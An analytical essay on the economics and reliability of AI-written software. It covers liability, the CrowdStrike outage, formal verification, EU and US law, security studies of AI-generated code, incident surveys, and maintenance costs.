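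Bank customers can at least change banks, but other victims have no dealings with the person who could have protected them. For example, attackers take over thousands of poorly protected computers and use them to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would happily pay $100 to protect their own computers would hardly pay $1 to keep attackers from using those computers to attack Amazon. Anderson and Moore compare this to air pollution, since people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear the full consequences. The same is true of someone who asks an agent for a small web service and puts it online without checking it.

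Makers also have a reason to hurry. A program with many users attracts developers who build things that work with it. Those additions attract more users, who then find it expensive to leave. Anderson calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such markets. Coding agents could increase this pressure to hurry, because rivals can copy a product sooner. They could also reduce the reward for being first, because an agent that moves a customer's records to a rival product makes leaving cheaper.

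### Quality that buyers cannot see

Even a buyer who would pay for careful work may not be able to recognize it. The economist George Akerlof explained the consequences in 1970 using the market for used cars, and Anderson applies his argument to software security. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car. Once buyers notice that they get only lemons, the price drops to $1,000, even though people would have paid $3,000 for a good car they could trust.

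Two password managers can look identical even if only one stores passwords safely. If customers can't tell them apart, the careful maker can't charge more to cover the cost of the extra work. A polished interface used to be a weak sign of quality, because it suggested that the company had money and a professional team. It is an even weaker sign now that an AI agent can produce one in an afternoon.

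The lemons argument overstates the problem for software in general, because buyers can judge a program's speed and ease of use during a free trial, and they can read reviews or ask colleagues. The argument does apply to faults that stay invisible until something goes wrong, especially security holes.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. It cites research by the consultancy Forrester, which found that nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents it had suffered or how much they had cost. The objection is stronger now, because a person who publishes code that an agent wrote and nobody read may not know whether it is any good. Forcing sellers to disclose what they know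 helps if they are hiding something, but ignorant sellers first need a reason to find out how good their product is.

Independent testing could help with both problems, depending on who pays the tester. Anderson describes an American scheme in which the government, as the buyer, had products evaluated for its own use. European governments replaced this with evaluations commissioned by sellers, who could choose the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. The later system had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

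### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-documented recent case of software harming people other than its maker involved no AI-written code, as far as anyone has reported. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting cyberattacks. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows machines, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). Gizmodo reports an estimate that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines says it canceled 7,000 flights and lost $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel.

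CrowdStrike has paid far less than the estimated loss. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, puts its expenses from the outage, after insurance, at $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year. The company recorded another $18.1 million in the three months to April 2026, bringing the total to about $196 million, or 3.6% of the estimated loss. In the same three months, it spent $175.6 million buying back its own shares.

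The 3.6% is a rough figure. It leaves out the extra products and better terms that CrowdStrike offered customers after the outage, and any sales it lost. But the $5.4 billion leaves out smaller companies, hospitals, foreign firms and stranded travelers, and some of the $196 million went to lawyers and advisers rather than victims. If Delta recovered the whole $550 million and insurance covered none of it, CrowdStrike's share would rise to about 14%.

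Few of the people who sued have got anywhere.

| Who sued | Main complaint | Position in CrowdStrike's filings of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | The company misled investors about its testing | Judge dismissed the case in January 2026, and nobody appealed in time |
| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors and officers failed in their duties | Courts dismissed the cases in March and April 2026 |
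| Airline passengers | Negligence and public nuisance | Judge dismissed the case in June 2025, and an appeals court agreed in May 2026 |
| Delta | Gross negligence, among other claims | Judge let part of the case continue, and the two sides are still gathering evidence |

The passengers lost because, according to Computer Weekly, the judge ruled that the US Airline Deregulation Act, a law meant to keep states from regulating airlines, overrode their claims. That reason was unrelated to how carefully CrowdStrike had worked.

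News reports differ on how much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike can proceed. A Reuters story in The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), says that Delta can pursue much of it. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says that the judge threw out the most serious allegations, including product liability, and that the contract will probably cap any damages. Both articles say that Delta may try to prove gross negligence, which is harder to show than ordinary carelessness. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have argued that Delta slowed its own recovery.

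Some victims may have received money out of court. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that, in a lawsuit over United Airlines' insurance, the insurer says third parties have already compensated United in full for its losses. The insurer has a motive to say this, since it is trying to avoid paying. CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says that insurance covers all of them.

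Bjarnason took CrowdStrike's share price as proof that there is "little to no downside to poor software quality". When he wrote, the price was probably close to its peak before the outage. That peak was just under $400, and CrowdStrike (2026) paid an average of $364.57 for the shares it bought back that spring. On November 20, 2026, a share cost about $229, according to the takeover terms described in Inquisitr's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler in about $43.9 billion stock deal* (2026). Adjusted for the four-for-one split in July, that equals about $918, more than double the earlier peak. By December 1, the price had slipped to $217, according to *CrowdStrike meldet starkes Quartal* (2026), a German summary of an analyst's view.

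At $229 a share, CrowdStrike was worth about $230 billion. The outage may have held the share price back, but the company's reported costs from it come to less than 0.1% of that $230 billion.

### What happens when care gets cheaper

A small model helps to separate the effects of cheaper care, more software and liability. Suppose a maker decides how much care, x, to put into a program, where care means testing, review and anything else that prevents failures. Each unit of care costs k. The program's failures do an expected harm of h/x, so doubling the care halves the harm. The maker bears a share s of that harm, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. The maker chooses x to minimize its own cost:

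kx + s·h/x

It keeps adding care until one more unit costs as much as it saves, which happens when k = s·h/x². Solving for x gives

x = √(s·h/k)

and the harm per product, h/x, is then √(h·k/s). The table sets h at 100 and compares a maker that bears 4% of the harm, close to CrowdStrike's share, with one that bears all of it.

| Price of care (k) | Maker's share (s) | Care chosen (x) | Harm per product | Harm from four products |
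|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Before AI, the careless maker sells one product that does 50 units of harm. If AI cuts the cost of care to a quarter, the maker doubles its care and the harm per product falls to 25. But if AI also leads to four times as many products, the total harm is 100, double the original amount. If AI makes features cheaper but doesn't make care cheaper, each of the four products still does 50 units of harm, and the total is 200.

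These results are less pessimistic than they look, because they depend on how much extra software people release and use. Demirer and colleagues found that developers with all the AI tools released about 30% more. A 30% increase in products would reduce total harm by 35% if care fell to a quarter of its old price, but would increase it by 30% if the price of care stayed the same.

If the careless maker had to pay for all the harm its software causes, that harm would fall from 50 to 10. The maker would spend 10 on care instead of 2, but the total cost to society, care plus harm, would fall from 52 to 20. AI would have to cut the price of care by a factor of 25 to reduce harm as much without changing the maker's share.

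The assumption that doubling care halves harm is arbitrary. If doubling care cut harm to a quarter, four times as many products with care at a quarter of the price would still do about 60% more harm in total. The harm from a failure, h, may also not stay at 100. AI makes it easier to find and exploit flaws as well as to defend against them, as BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) notes. If attackers' new tools raised h to 400, that would cancel all the benefit of cheaper care. But many of the extra programs will be tiny, with few users, so their h will be far below 100.

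Most importantly, the model leaves out the benefit of the extra products. Suppose a new program is worth 40 to its users, all the harm falls on people who don't use it, and care costs 0.25 a unit. If the maker pays for 4% of the harm, it spends 1 on care and the program causes harm of 25. People as a whole are then 14 better off, before counting the cost of writing the program. Total harm can therefore double while people as a whole still gain.

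Now suppose the program is worth only 10 to its users. Society loses 16 on it, but the maker still releases it because its own costs are only 2, with 1 for care and 1 for its share of the harm. If the maker bore all the harm, its costs would be 10 and it would have no reason to release the program. Cheaper code makes this problem worse, because the high cost of writing software used to stop many programs that were worth little. This is the strongest reason to expect that some new software will leave society worse off.

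### Can AI make care cheaper?

Care might get cheaper through methods such as automatic tests, automatic review and machine searches for flaws. The most ambitious method is formal verification, in which someone states precisely what a program must or must not do and then proves mathematically that the code obeys that statement. The proof covers every input the statement mentions, whereas a test shows only that the program works on the inputs somebody tried.

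An example in Anderson's paper shows why that matters for security. Suppose a large program has a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of them, and so has probably missed the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the defender's total at 100,000, but his assumptions give 10,000, which makes his case stronger. Proving that a whole class of bugs is absent means the defender doesn't have to find those bugs one by one before attackers do.

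Until recently, proofs were far too expensive for ordinary software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler whose proofs run to eight times as many lines as the compiler. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this. If a model writes an invalid proof, it does no damage, because a small, separately verified program called a proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

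*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Libraries are pieces of code that many other programs reuse, so one proof can protect many users.

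The result is good evidence that one kind of care has become much cheaper, but the comparison with seL4 makes it look more impressive than it is. The seL4 team proved that its kernel does what its full specification requires. The new proofs cover narrower properties. For example, some show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Those proofs don't show that the library gives correct answers, or that a different program using it is safe. Anthropic sells Claude, so it also had reason to choose a task that Claude does well.

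Someone must still decide what to prove. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to writing the specification, which takes expertise but is far quicker than writing the proof by hand. This is Brooks's essential difficulty again, since a proof cannot show whether a company wanted the right thing.

Program size also limits formal verification. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends using AI tools to verify widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and suggests looking for other measures that scale to larger ones. Mozilla could verify a part of Firefox this way much sooner than the whole browser.

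CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to Falcon trying to read a 21st item of data when it had received only 20. Proofs can rule out this kind of memory error, so cheap proofs might have prevented the outage. But Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by trying the update on a single computer, and sending it to a few customers first would have limited the damage. Both precautions were already cheap in 2024, so the price of care, k, was not the obstacle, and cutting it further might not have helped.

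### Software for oneself and software for strangers

Someone who builds a program only for their own use bears nearly all the harm when it fails, so s is close to 1. They don't face Akerlof's problem, because they are both buyer and seller. If a home-made budgeting tool adds up the wrong column, its maker bears the loss and has good reason to fix it. Someone who writes a careless script to rename holiday photos is probably taking the right amount of care.

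Litt and others expect people to build many of the tools they now rent. If they do, more software will be controlled by the people it can hurt, which favors the optimists. A faulty home-made program also fails for one household, not 8 million computers at once. Malo and colleagues' formula works well for an internal tool if only the company itself bears the losses.

A tool is no longer purely personal once it holds other people's information. A sports club treasurer who builds a membership app with an AI agent may consider it a personal tool, but it holds the addresses and bank details of 200 members, many of whom may be children. If that data leaks, the treasurer bears almost none of the harm. A small company's home-made payroll program is similar, because the staff suffer if it pays them late.

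People who have a reason to take care also need to know how. The treasurer may care about the members and still not know that anyone on the internet can open the database. An agent that set up access controls without being asked would do more to protect this app than any change in the treasurer's incentives.

### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers can make software makers liable for more of the harm their products cause, or require a minimum level of care. The European Union is doing both. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 version already made producers pay for injuries from defective products even if they had not been careless, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems. Victims must show that the product was defective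 and caused the damage, but a court can presume this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. Makers stay responsible for defects in updates they control, and they can't use their terms of use to escape liability.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it. So neither Delta nor a traveler who had lost only a holiday could have used it against CrowdStrike. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds a faulty open-source library into a product it sells is still liable for the product, so it has a reason to prefer verified libraries.

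The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets minimum security requirements for most devices and software sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they must sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

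The act also slightly addresses hidden quality. Makers must tell buyers how long they will supply security updates, which lets buyers compare products. But most makers can assess their own products, and where the act requires an outside assessment, the maker pays for it, an arrangement Anderson warned against. The fines go to governments, so victims still have to sue for compensation.

The United States has no general law that makes software companies liable when their products fail. Software licenses usually disclaim responsibility or cap what a customer can recover, often at roughly the fees paid. Many state courts won't let people sue for negligence over a purely financial loss, and judges have often declined to treat software as a product. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed shifting liability onto software makers, but Congress never passed such a law. Regulators can pursue a company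 that makes false promises about security. Courts are more receptive to claims when someone gets hurt. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app, over her son's suicide.

There is a reasonable case for capping liability between companies. Delta could insure itself, keep spare systems or negotiate better terms, and it knew far better than CrowdStrike what an hour of downtime would cost it. A security company with unlimited liability for its customers' losses would have to charge much more and might refuse to serve airlines. Customers who know that someone else will pay may also take less care. None of these arguments applies to the passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike to negotiate and probably didn't know that Delta used it.

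Liability also does little to deter software makers who have few assets. One person using an AI agent can now release an app that a million people use, and if it leaks their data, a court can't collect more than that person owns. CrowdStrike, by contrast, could have afforded to pay damages. For such small makers, rules that apply before anyone is harmed are more practical, such as compulsory insurance or checks by the app store that distributes the program.

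## How reliable AI-written code is

The cost of software failures depends on how often AI-written code fails. That can mean the number of faults per change or the total number that users run into, and one can fall while the other rises. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and 5% of them cause a failure, which makes five failures. If AI raises the number of changes to 300 and cuts the failure rate to 3%, the team has nine failures a month.

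A failure rate for AI-written code also means little without the rate for human programmers, who write insecure code too. Such comparisons are scarce, and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that researchers have compared the security of AI and human code much more narrowly than they have tested AI code alone. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, some of which reported improvements and others new risks.

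### Code straight from the model

Laboratory tests examine the code a model writes before anyone has corrected it. Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, has run one of these tests for several years, and for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) it gave 80 tasks to 11 new models. Across the more than 100 models it has tested so far, the code passed the security check 56% of the time on average, barely up from 55% before. The best of the new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode found that models built for coding did no better than general ones.

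Each task behind the 56% pass rate gives the model a chance to introduce one of four kinds of vulnerability. Much ordinary code offers no such chance, so the figure doesn't mean that 44% of AI-written code is insecure. A function that adds up an invoice, for example, can hardly contain a cross-site scripting hole, which lets an attacker plant a script in a web page, for example in a comment, and have it run in other visitors' browsers. Models passed only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks, according to the infographic *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). If the four kinds count equally, models must have passed about 70% of the tasks on the other three, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different overall pass rate.

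Veracode's headline figures include no score for human programmers on the same tasks, but the trend is still informative. Models became much better at writing code that works, while their security scores hardly moved. This is probably because training rewards passing tests, and a page with a cross-site scripting hole usually passes ordinary tests. Veracode benefits when companies worry about code security, and the models it tested are no longer the newest, but the result still matters to anyone who asks a model for a web page without mentioning security.

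### Code that people kept

Programmers reject, correct and test what a model gives them, so the code in real projects could be better than the raw output. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked this on GitHub in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched for comments crediting one of 11 AI tools, such as "by ChatGPT", and worked out which function or file each comment described. For comparison, they took human code of similar length, in the same language and from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. The sample had about 37,000 AI-written functions and other fragments, 65,000 human ones, and several thousand whole files. They inspected by hand 100 of the functions attributed to AI and found that 87 were AI-written.

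CodeQL, a program that scans code for patterns known to cause trouble, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. About 70% of that gap comes from clutter that rarely does harm, such as values that a program stores and never uses. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI-written code and 0.52 for human code.

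How reliable AI-written Python looks depends on whether it is compared with AI-written code in other languages or with Python written by people. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub in which Python had the highest rate of vulnerabilities, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. But Mao and colleagues found fewer high-risk alerts in AI-written Python than in the Python that people had written for the same projects. AI did worse than people in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby.

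The study by Mao and colleagues covers only code whose developers disclosed using AI, and they may be more careful than those who didn't. Most of the code came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the data end in December 2025, so the study provides little evidence about agents that write whole programs. CodeQL also detects only known patterns, so it would miss an error such as a shop charging the wrong price.

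Mistakes of that sort come to light when people use the program, and later changes to the code give some evidence of them. In the first week after a change, AI-written and human code needed about the same amount of further work. Over the next one to three months, programmers returned to the AI-written code more often, and were slightly more likely to make a change with a word such as "fix" in its description. A small share of the changes accounted for most of the difference. Some of it may be unrelated to faults, because the AI-written code was newer and people often keep adjusting new features.

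### What kinds of mistake AI makes

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, collected mistakes that programmers blamed on AI. They searched descriptions of changes on GitHub from January 2022 to October 2025 and found 914 changes that seemed to repair AI's errors. Removing duplicates, changes that were no longer available and false matches, such as bugs that an AI had found rather than caused, left 230. They also read 299 conversations in which ChatGPT had apologized or conceded a point, and interviewed 20 people who use AI tools. From these sources they identified 87 kinds of problem.

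About a quarter of the cases were errors that stop a program from being built, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. These waste the programmer's time but seldom reach users. The largest group, about 39%, was code that does the wrong thing. In one project, Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no reason. In another, it updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and made up the value the script uses to verify the file, so the script would have rejected the correct download. Nineteen of the 20 people interviewed described bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code.

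The list also suggests that people filter out many of the worst mistakes. A wrong approach accounted for about 12% of the faulty exchanges with ChatGPT but only 3% of the repairs to saved code. Programmers probably notice when the whole approach is wrong and don't save the code. A missing check for an unusual input is easier to overlook, and it was among the most common faults in both collections. One programmer, describing a repair, blamed Copilot "and my poor review skills".

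In 70 of the 186 cases where the researchers could identify a cause, the fault came from the request. Usually the person had left out a requirement, as in Lin's login page example.

Because Tufano and colleagues collected only mistakes, they can't say how often AI makes them or whether people make fewer. Eight of the 20 interviewees thought many of AI's faults resembled human ones, and three compared them to the work of junior developers.

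### Faults per change and faults in total

To find out whether failures have increased, researchers need records from inside companies. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses two years of data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Bugs per developer were 54% higher when teams used AI heavily than when they used it little. The same comparison a year earlier showed a 9% increase, according to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*.

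Faros reports that heavy AI users merged 16% more pull requests per developer, and its *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports 28% more bugs per pull request. Together, those figures imply about 49% more bugs per developer, close to the reported 54%. But the average pull request also grew by 51%. If these averages can be combined, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%, which agrees with what Mao and colleagues found in public projects. Pull requests may therefore have more bugs because they contain more code, not because AI-written code is buggier per line.

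Incidents (failures in software already in use) more than tripled per pull request, which is far more than the growth in size could account for. Faulty code may have become more likely to go unnoticed, since Faros found that 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. Companies may also have started recording incidents more thoroughly, or the heaviest users of AI may have been in a hurry for other reasons. The comparison, which comes from a vendor, can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between heavy and light users.

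DORA, Google's research program on software teams, found a weaker form of the same pattern. In its 2025 survey, teams that used more AI delivered software less reliably, and Google Cloud (2025) suggested that making more changes exposes weak testing and slow feedback. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), summarizes a later DORA report in which monthly incidents rose by nearly 60% and the share of changes that fail rose from 5% to 6%. If both figures describe the same teams, the number of changes must have risen by about a third, which would make volume a bigger cause of the extra incidents than the higher failure rate.

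| Source | Comparison | Fault rate | Total faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Human code in the same projects | High-risk alerts per line about equal | Not measured |
| Faros | Heavy and light use of AI | Bugs per pull request up 28% | Bugs per developer up 54% |
| DORA, as the blog post summarizes it | After and before adopting AI | Failed changes up from 5% to 6% | Monthly incidents up nearly 60% |

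The evidence that total faults are rising is stronger than the evidence that AI-written code is worse. Both sources that measured totals found a large increase, but the fault rate depends on whether researchers count faults per line or per change. A company that wants to avoid outages should care more about the rate per change, because it releases code in changes.

### What a survey of outages can show

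In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software, 81% said that their organization had had an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the past six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). The figure comes from Undo, a debugging company that also sponsored CISQ's estimate of the cost of poor software, and the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). In October 2026, the technology press reported the result as four in five organizations having suffered an outage because of AI code.

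Companies that release a lot of software should expect this even if AI is a good programmer. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in six months, AI writes half of them, and one change in 200 causes an incident, whoever wrote it. The chance that at least one of AI's 500 changes causes an incident is 1 − (199/200)^500, or 92%. If AI's changes were only half as risky as people's, the chance would still be 71%. Assuming that AI writes half is realistic, since DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI now writes more than half of merged code. To compare the risks of AI-written and human-written changes, Undo would have had to ask how many incidents each caused.

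The survey does show that AI-linked incidents are common enough for managers to notice. The managers' other answers are more useful, though they are estimates and not measurements. They said engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before the team fully understood it. They also reported little gain in speed, with 79% saying releases were no faster than before AI.

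Companies with something to sell have published similar surveys. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) has the same weakness as Undo's, although it does cover serious failures, finding that one in four organizations had a complete outage. *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, comes closer to comparing AI code with human code. Most respondents rated AI code above human code when they reviewed it, but 78% reported more incidents once it was in use. Both findings can be true, because code that is better on average can still cause more incidents if there is much more of it, and reviewers can miss subtle bugs in code they rate highly.

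### Named incidents

Clear cases of AI-written code harming users are hard to establish, partly because companies dispute the causes. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had an outage after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon called it a user error. Internal documents prepared for a meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later "trend of incidents" at the company, but someone deleted that before the meeting. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a system that let an engineer's mistake spread too far.

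Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the engineer. But the two accounts don't really conflict. If an engineer gives a tool permission to alter a live system and the tool breaks it, both the permission and the tool's mistake contributed to the failure.

In the newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely Orosz mentions that code written and reviewed by AI at Meta led to the hacking of a former American president's account. That would clearly show harm to a user and the danger of letting AI check AI, but he gives it only one sentence.

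### Spotify

AI more than doubled the number of code changes Spotify merges each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Tyson Singer, who runs technology there, denies that poor AI code is the problem and argues in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that the company's ways of measuring and protecting quality have to keep up with the pace of change. For example, each release of the mobile app can look healthy while small faults build up over many releases.

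Orosz is more critical of Spotify and suspects that its leaders put AI ahead of reliability. He stopped publishing video episodes of his podcast there after outages on May 20, June 17 and June 24, 2026 disrupted three of his releases. Two of the outages, as he and Singer explain them, sound like the result of ordinary engineering mistakes. In May, programmers had added a new check on episodes without connecting it to the step that publishes them. In one of the June outages, a scheduled job competed with new episodes for computing power at a time when each episode needed more of it and a scheduling bug had cut capacity by about 10%.

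Neither explanation covers whether AI wrote any of the faulty code. AI may well have helped write it, since 73% of Spotify's pull requests involve AI, according to a summary that Orosz quotes. Once AI is involved in most changes, it will be involved in most incidents too, so its involvement is no longer informative. Incident rates from before and after a company adopted AI would be far more useful, but no large company seems to have published them.

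Singer describes one failure of automation, in which an automatic upgrade to software that Spotify's programs rely on passed every check and then failed in use, affecting listeners. The upgrade may not have involved a language model, because Spotify was making such upgrades automatically for years before it had agents. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of which the system merged without human review.

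A company that doubles the number of changes it makes has to halve the share that fail to keep the number of failures the same. Spotify has strengthened its checks, but much of what it altered is meant to make failures shorter and less harmful. It now makes automatic changes during the working hours of the team that owns the program, so someone is there to notice problems. It has expanded its ability to undo changes, added monitoring so staff learn of publishing failures before creators do, and given new uploads priority when computing power is short. It also doubled its reserve capacity at the edge of its network after an incident in May.

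## Whether the gain in speed lasts

A company that doubles the number of changes it makes, as Spotify did, usually ends up with more software to maintain. This leaves less time for new features, so a team that writes faster today could be slower in three years. Whether that happens depends mainly on how much upkeep each piece of code needs.

### The arithmetic of upkeep

Suppose a team has one month of effort to spend each month. A feature takes c months to write, and after that it needs m months of maintenance every month for as long as it exists. A team with N features spends mN on upkeep, which leaves 1 − mN for new work, so it adds (1 − mN)/c features a month. When N reaches 1/m, upkeep takes all of the team's time and it can't add anything more. A team that starts with no features has, after t months,

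N = (1/m) × (1 − e^(−mt/c))

where e is about 2.718. The writing time, c, affects only how quickly the team approaches its ceiling. The ceiling itself depends on m alone. If c is 1 and m is 0.02, the team can never keep more than 50 features alive, and halving c leaves that number at 50. The table shows how many features the team has if AI halves the writing time, with different effects on upkeep.

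| Months | By hand | Twice as fast, same upkeep | Twice as fast, double upkeep | Twice as fast, half upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 19 | 15 | 21 |
| 24 | 19 | 31 | 21 | 38 |
| 36 | 26 | 38 | 24 | 51 |
| 60 | 35 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| 120 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 91 |
| Ceiling | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

If upkeep per feature stays the same, the faster team starts by adding two features a month instead of one, but its maintenance work also grows faster. After about 35 months, it adds fewer features a month than it would have by hand, so its lead peaks at about a dozen features and then slowly shrinks. It is still better off after three years, with 38 features instead of 26, and its users got them sooner.

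If upkeep per feature doubles, the ceiling drops to 25 features. After a year the team adds fewer features a month than it would by hand, and after about 30 months it has fewer in total. If upkeep per feature halves along with the writing time, the team always has twice as many features as it would by hand.

The software consultant James Shore makes this argument with a slightly more detailed model in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (quoted in Willison, 2026). He assumes that each month of writing code creates ten days of maintenance in the first year and five days in every later year. Five days a year is about 2% of working time, the same as the m of 0.02 above. On these assumptions, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after two and a half years.

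Shore then has the team adopt an agent in its 37th month, doubling its output. If the new code needs as much upkeep as the old, the team is back to its previous pace after 19 months, and after 40 months it is slower than if it had never used AI. If the new code needs twice as much, the team is back to its previous pace after only five months. He concludes that upkeep must fall by the same factor that output rises, so a team writing three times as fast needs code that takes a third of the work to maintain. Otherwise, he says, the team is left with a permanent maintenance burden after the gain in speed is gone.

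That is too harsh if upkeep per feature stays the same, since in the simple model the team still comes out ahead in total. Shore also invented his figures. He suggests asking 50 developers to estimate the cost of maintenance, then supplies the answer they might give. He finds his model believable because his clients were mostly startups whose teams had slowed down after five to nine years, though he concedes that they had not slowed quite as much as it predicts. He thinks they may have left bugs unfixed, hired more people or rewritten the program from scratch.

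Both models assume that a team keeps everything it builds. Deleting a feature that nobody uses frees time at once, and a script that someone throws away after a week needs almost no upkeep. But features interact, so the fiftieth may be harder to maintain than the fifth, which would make the ceiling lower than 1/m.

Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, replied to Shore in *Just aim the cannon correctly* (2026), on his blog Applied Cartography. He agrees that maintenance determines how productive a team is in the long run, but says companies can use agents to reduce it. He spent most of his AI-assisted time in 2026 on work such as removing dependencies and having agents diagnose problems, and he reports an outsized return. In the model, this lowers m instead of c. He also describes a temptation the model leaves out, which is that agents nearly always agree that a feature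 is worth building. He says people thought hard about whether they wanted a feature when it took a week to set up, but tend to say yes when it takes an afternoon.

Shore adds in a postscript that AI could also help by making maintenance faster, even if the code is no easier to maintain. So he and Duke agree about the arithmetic but differ over whether people are likely to use agents this way.

### What happened in open-source projects

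*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened when GitHub projects started using Cursor, the code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. Teams can store instructions to Cursor's AI in a file alongside their code, so the date this file first appeared shows roughly when a project adopted Cursor. The researchers found 806 projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that never adopted it but were similar in age, activity and recent growth, and compared how the two groups changed up to August 2025.

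In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects made an estimated 55% more commits than they otherwise would have, and added several times as many lines of code. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure showed a significant gain. But two signs of technical debt rose and stayed high. SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, gave 30% more warnings, and the code's "cognitive complexity", an estimate of how hard it is to follow, rose by 41%. Nesting conditions inside one another, for example, raises this score.

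Both figures are totals for a whole project, so they can rise as the amount of code grows, even if the code is no worse. When He and colleagues allowed for that growth in another analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the extra debt therefore seems to come from writing more code, the case where upkeep per feature stays about the same. A smaller part comes from code that is harder to follow.

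The debt can't have wiped out the gain in speed on its own. Hao He and colleagues estimated how complexity and warnings affect the amount of code a project adds in the following month. By their estimates, a 41% rise in complexity would cut that amount by about a fifth. Complexity would have had to rise by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel the whole gain from Cursor.

The upkeep model also implies that when a gain disappears in two months, most of the loss has some cause other than upkeep. If AI doubles a team's writing speed and upkeep per feature stays the same, then after six months the team should still be adding 77% more features than it would without AI. Even in Shore's harsher case, the team takes five months to fall back to its old pace.

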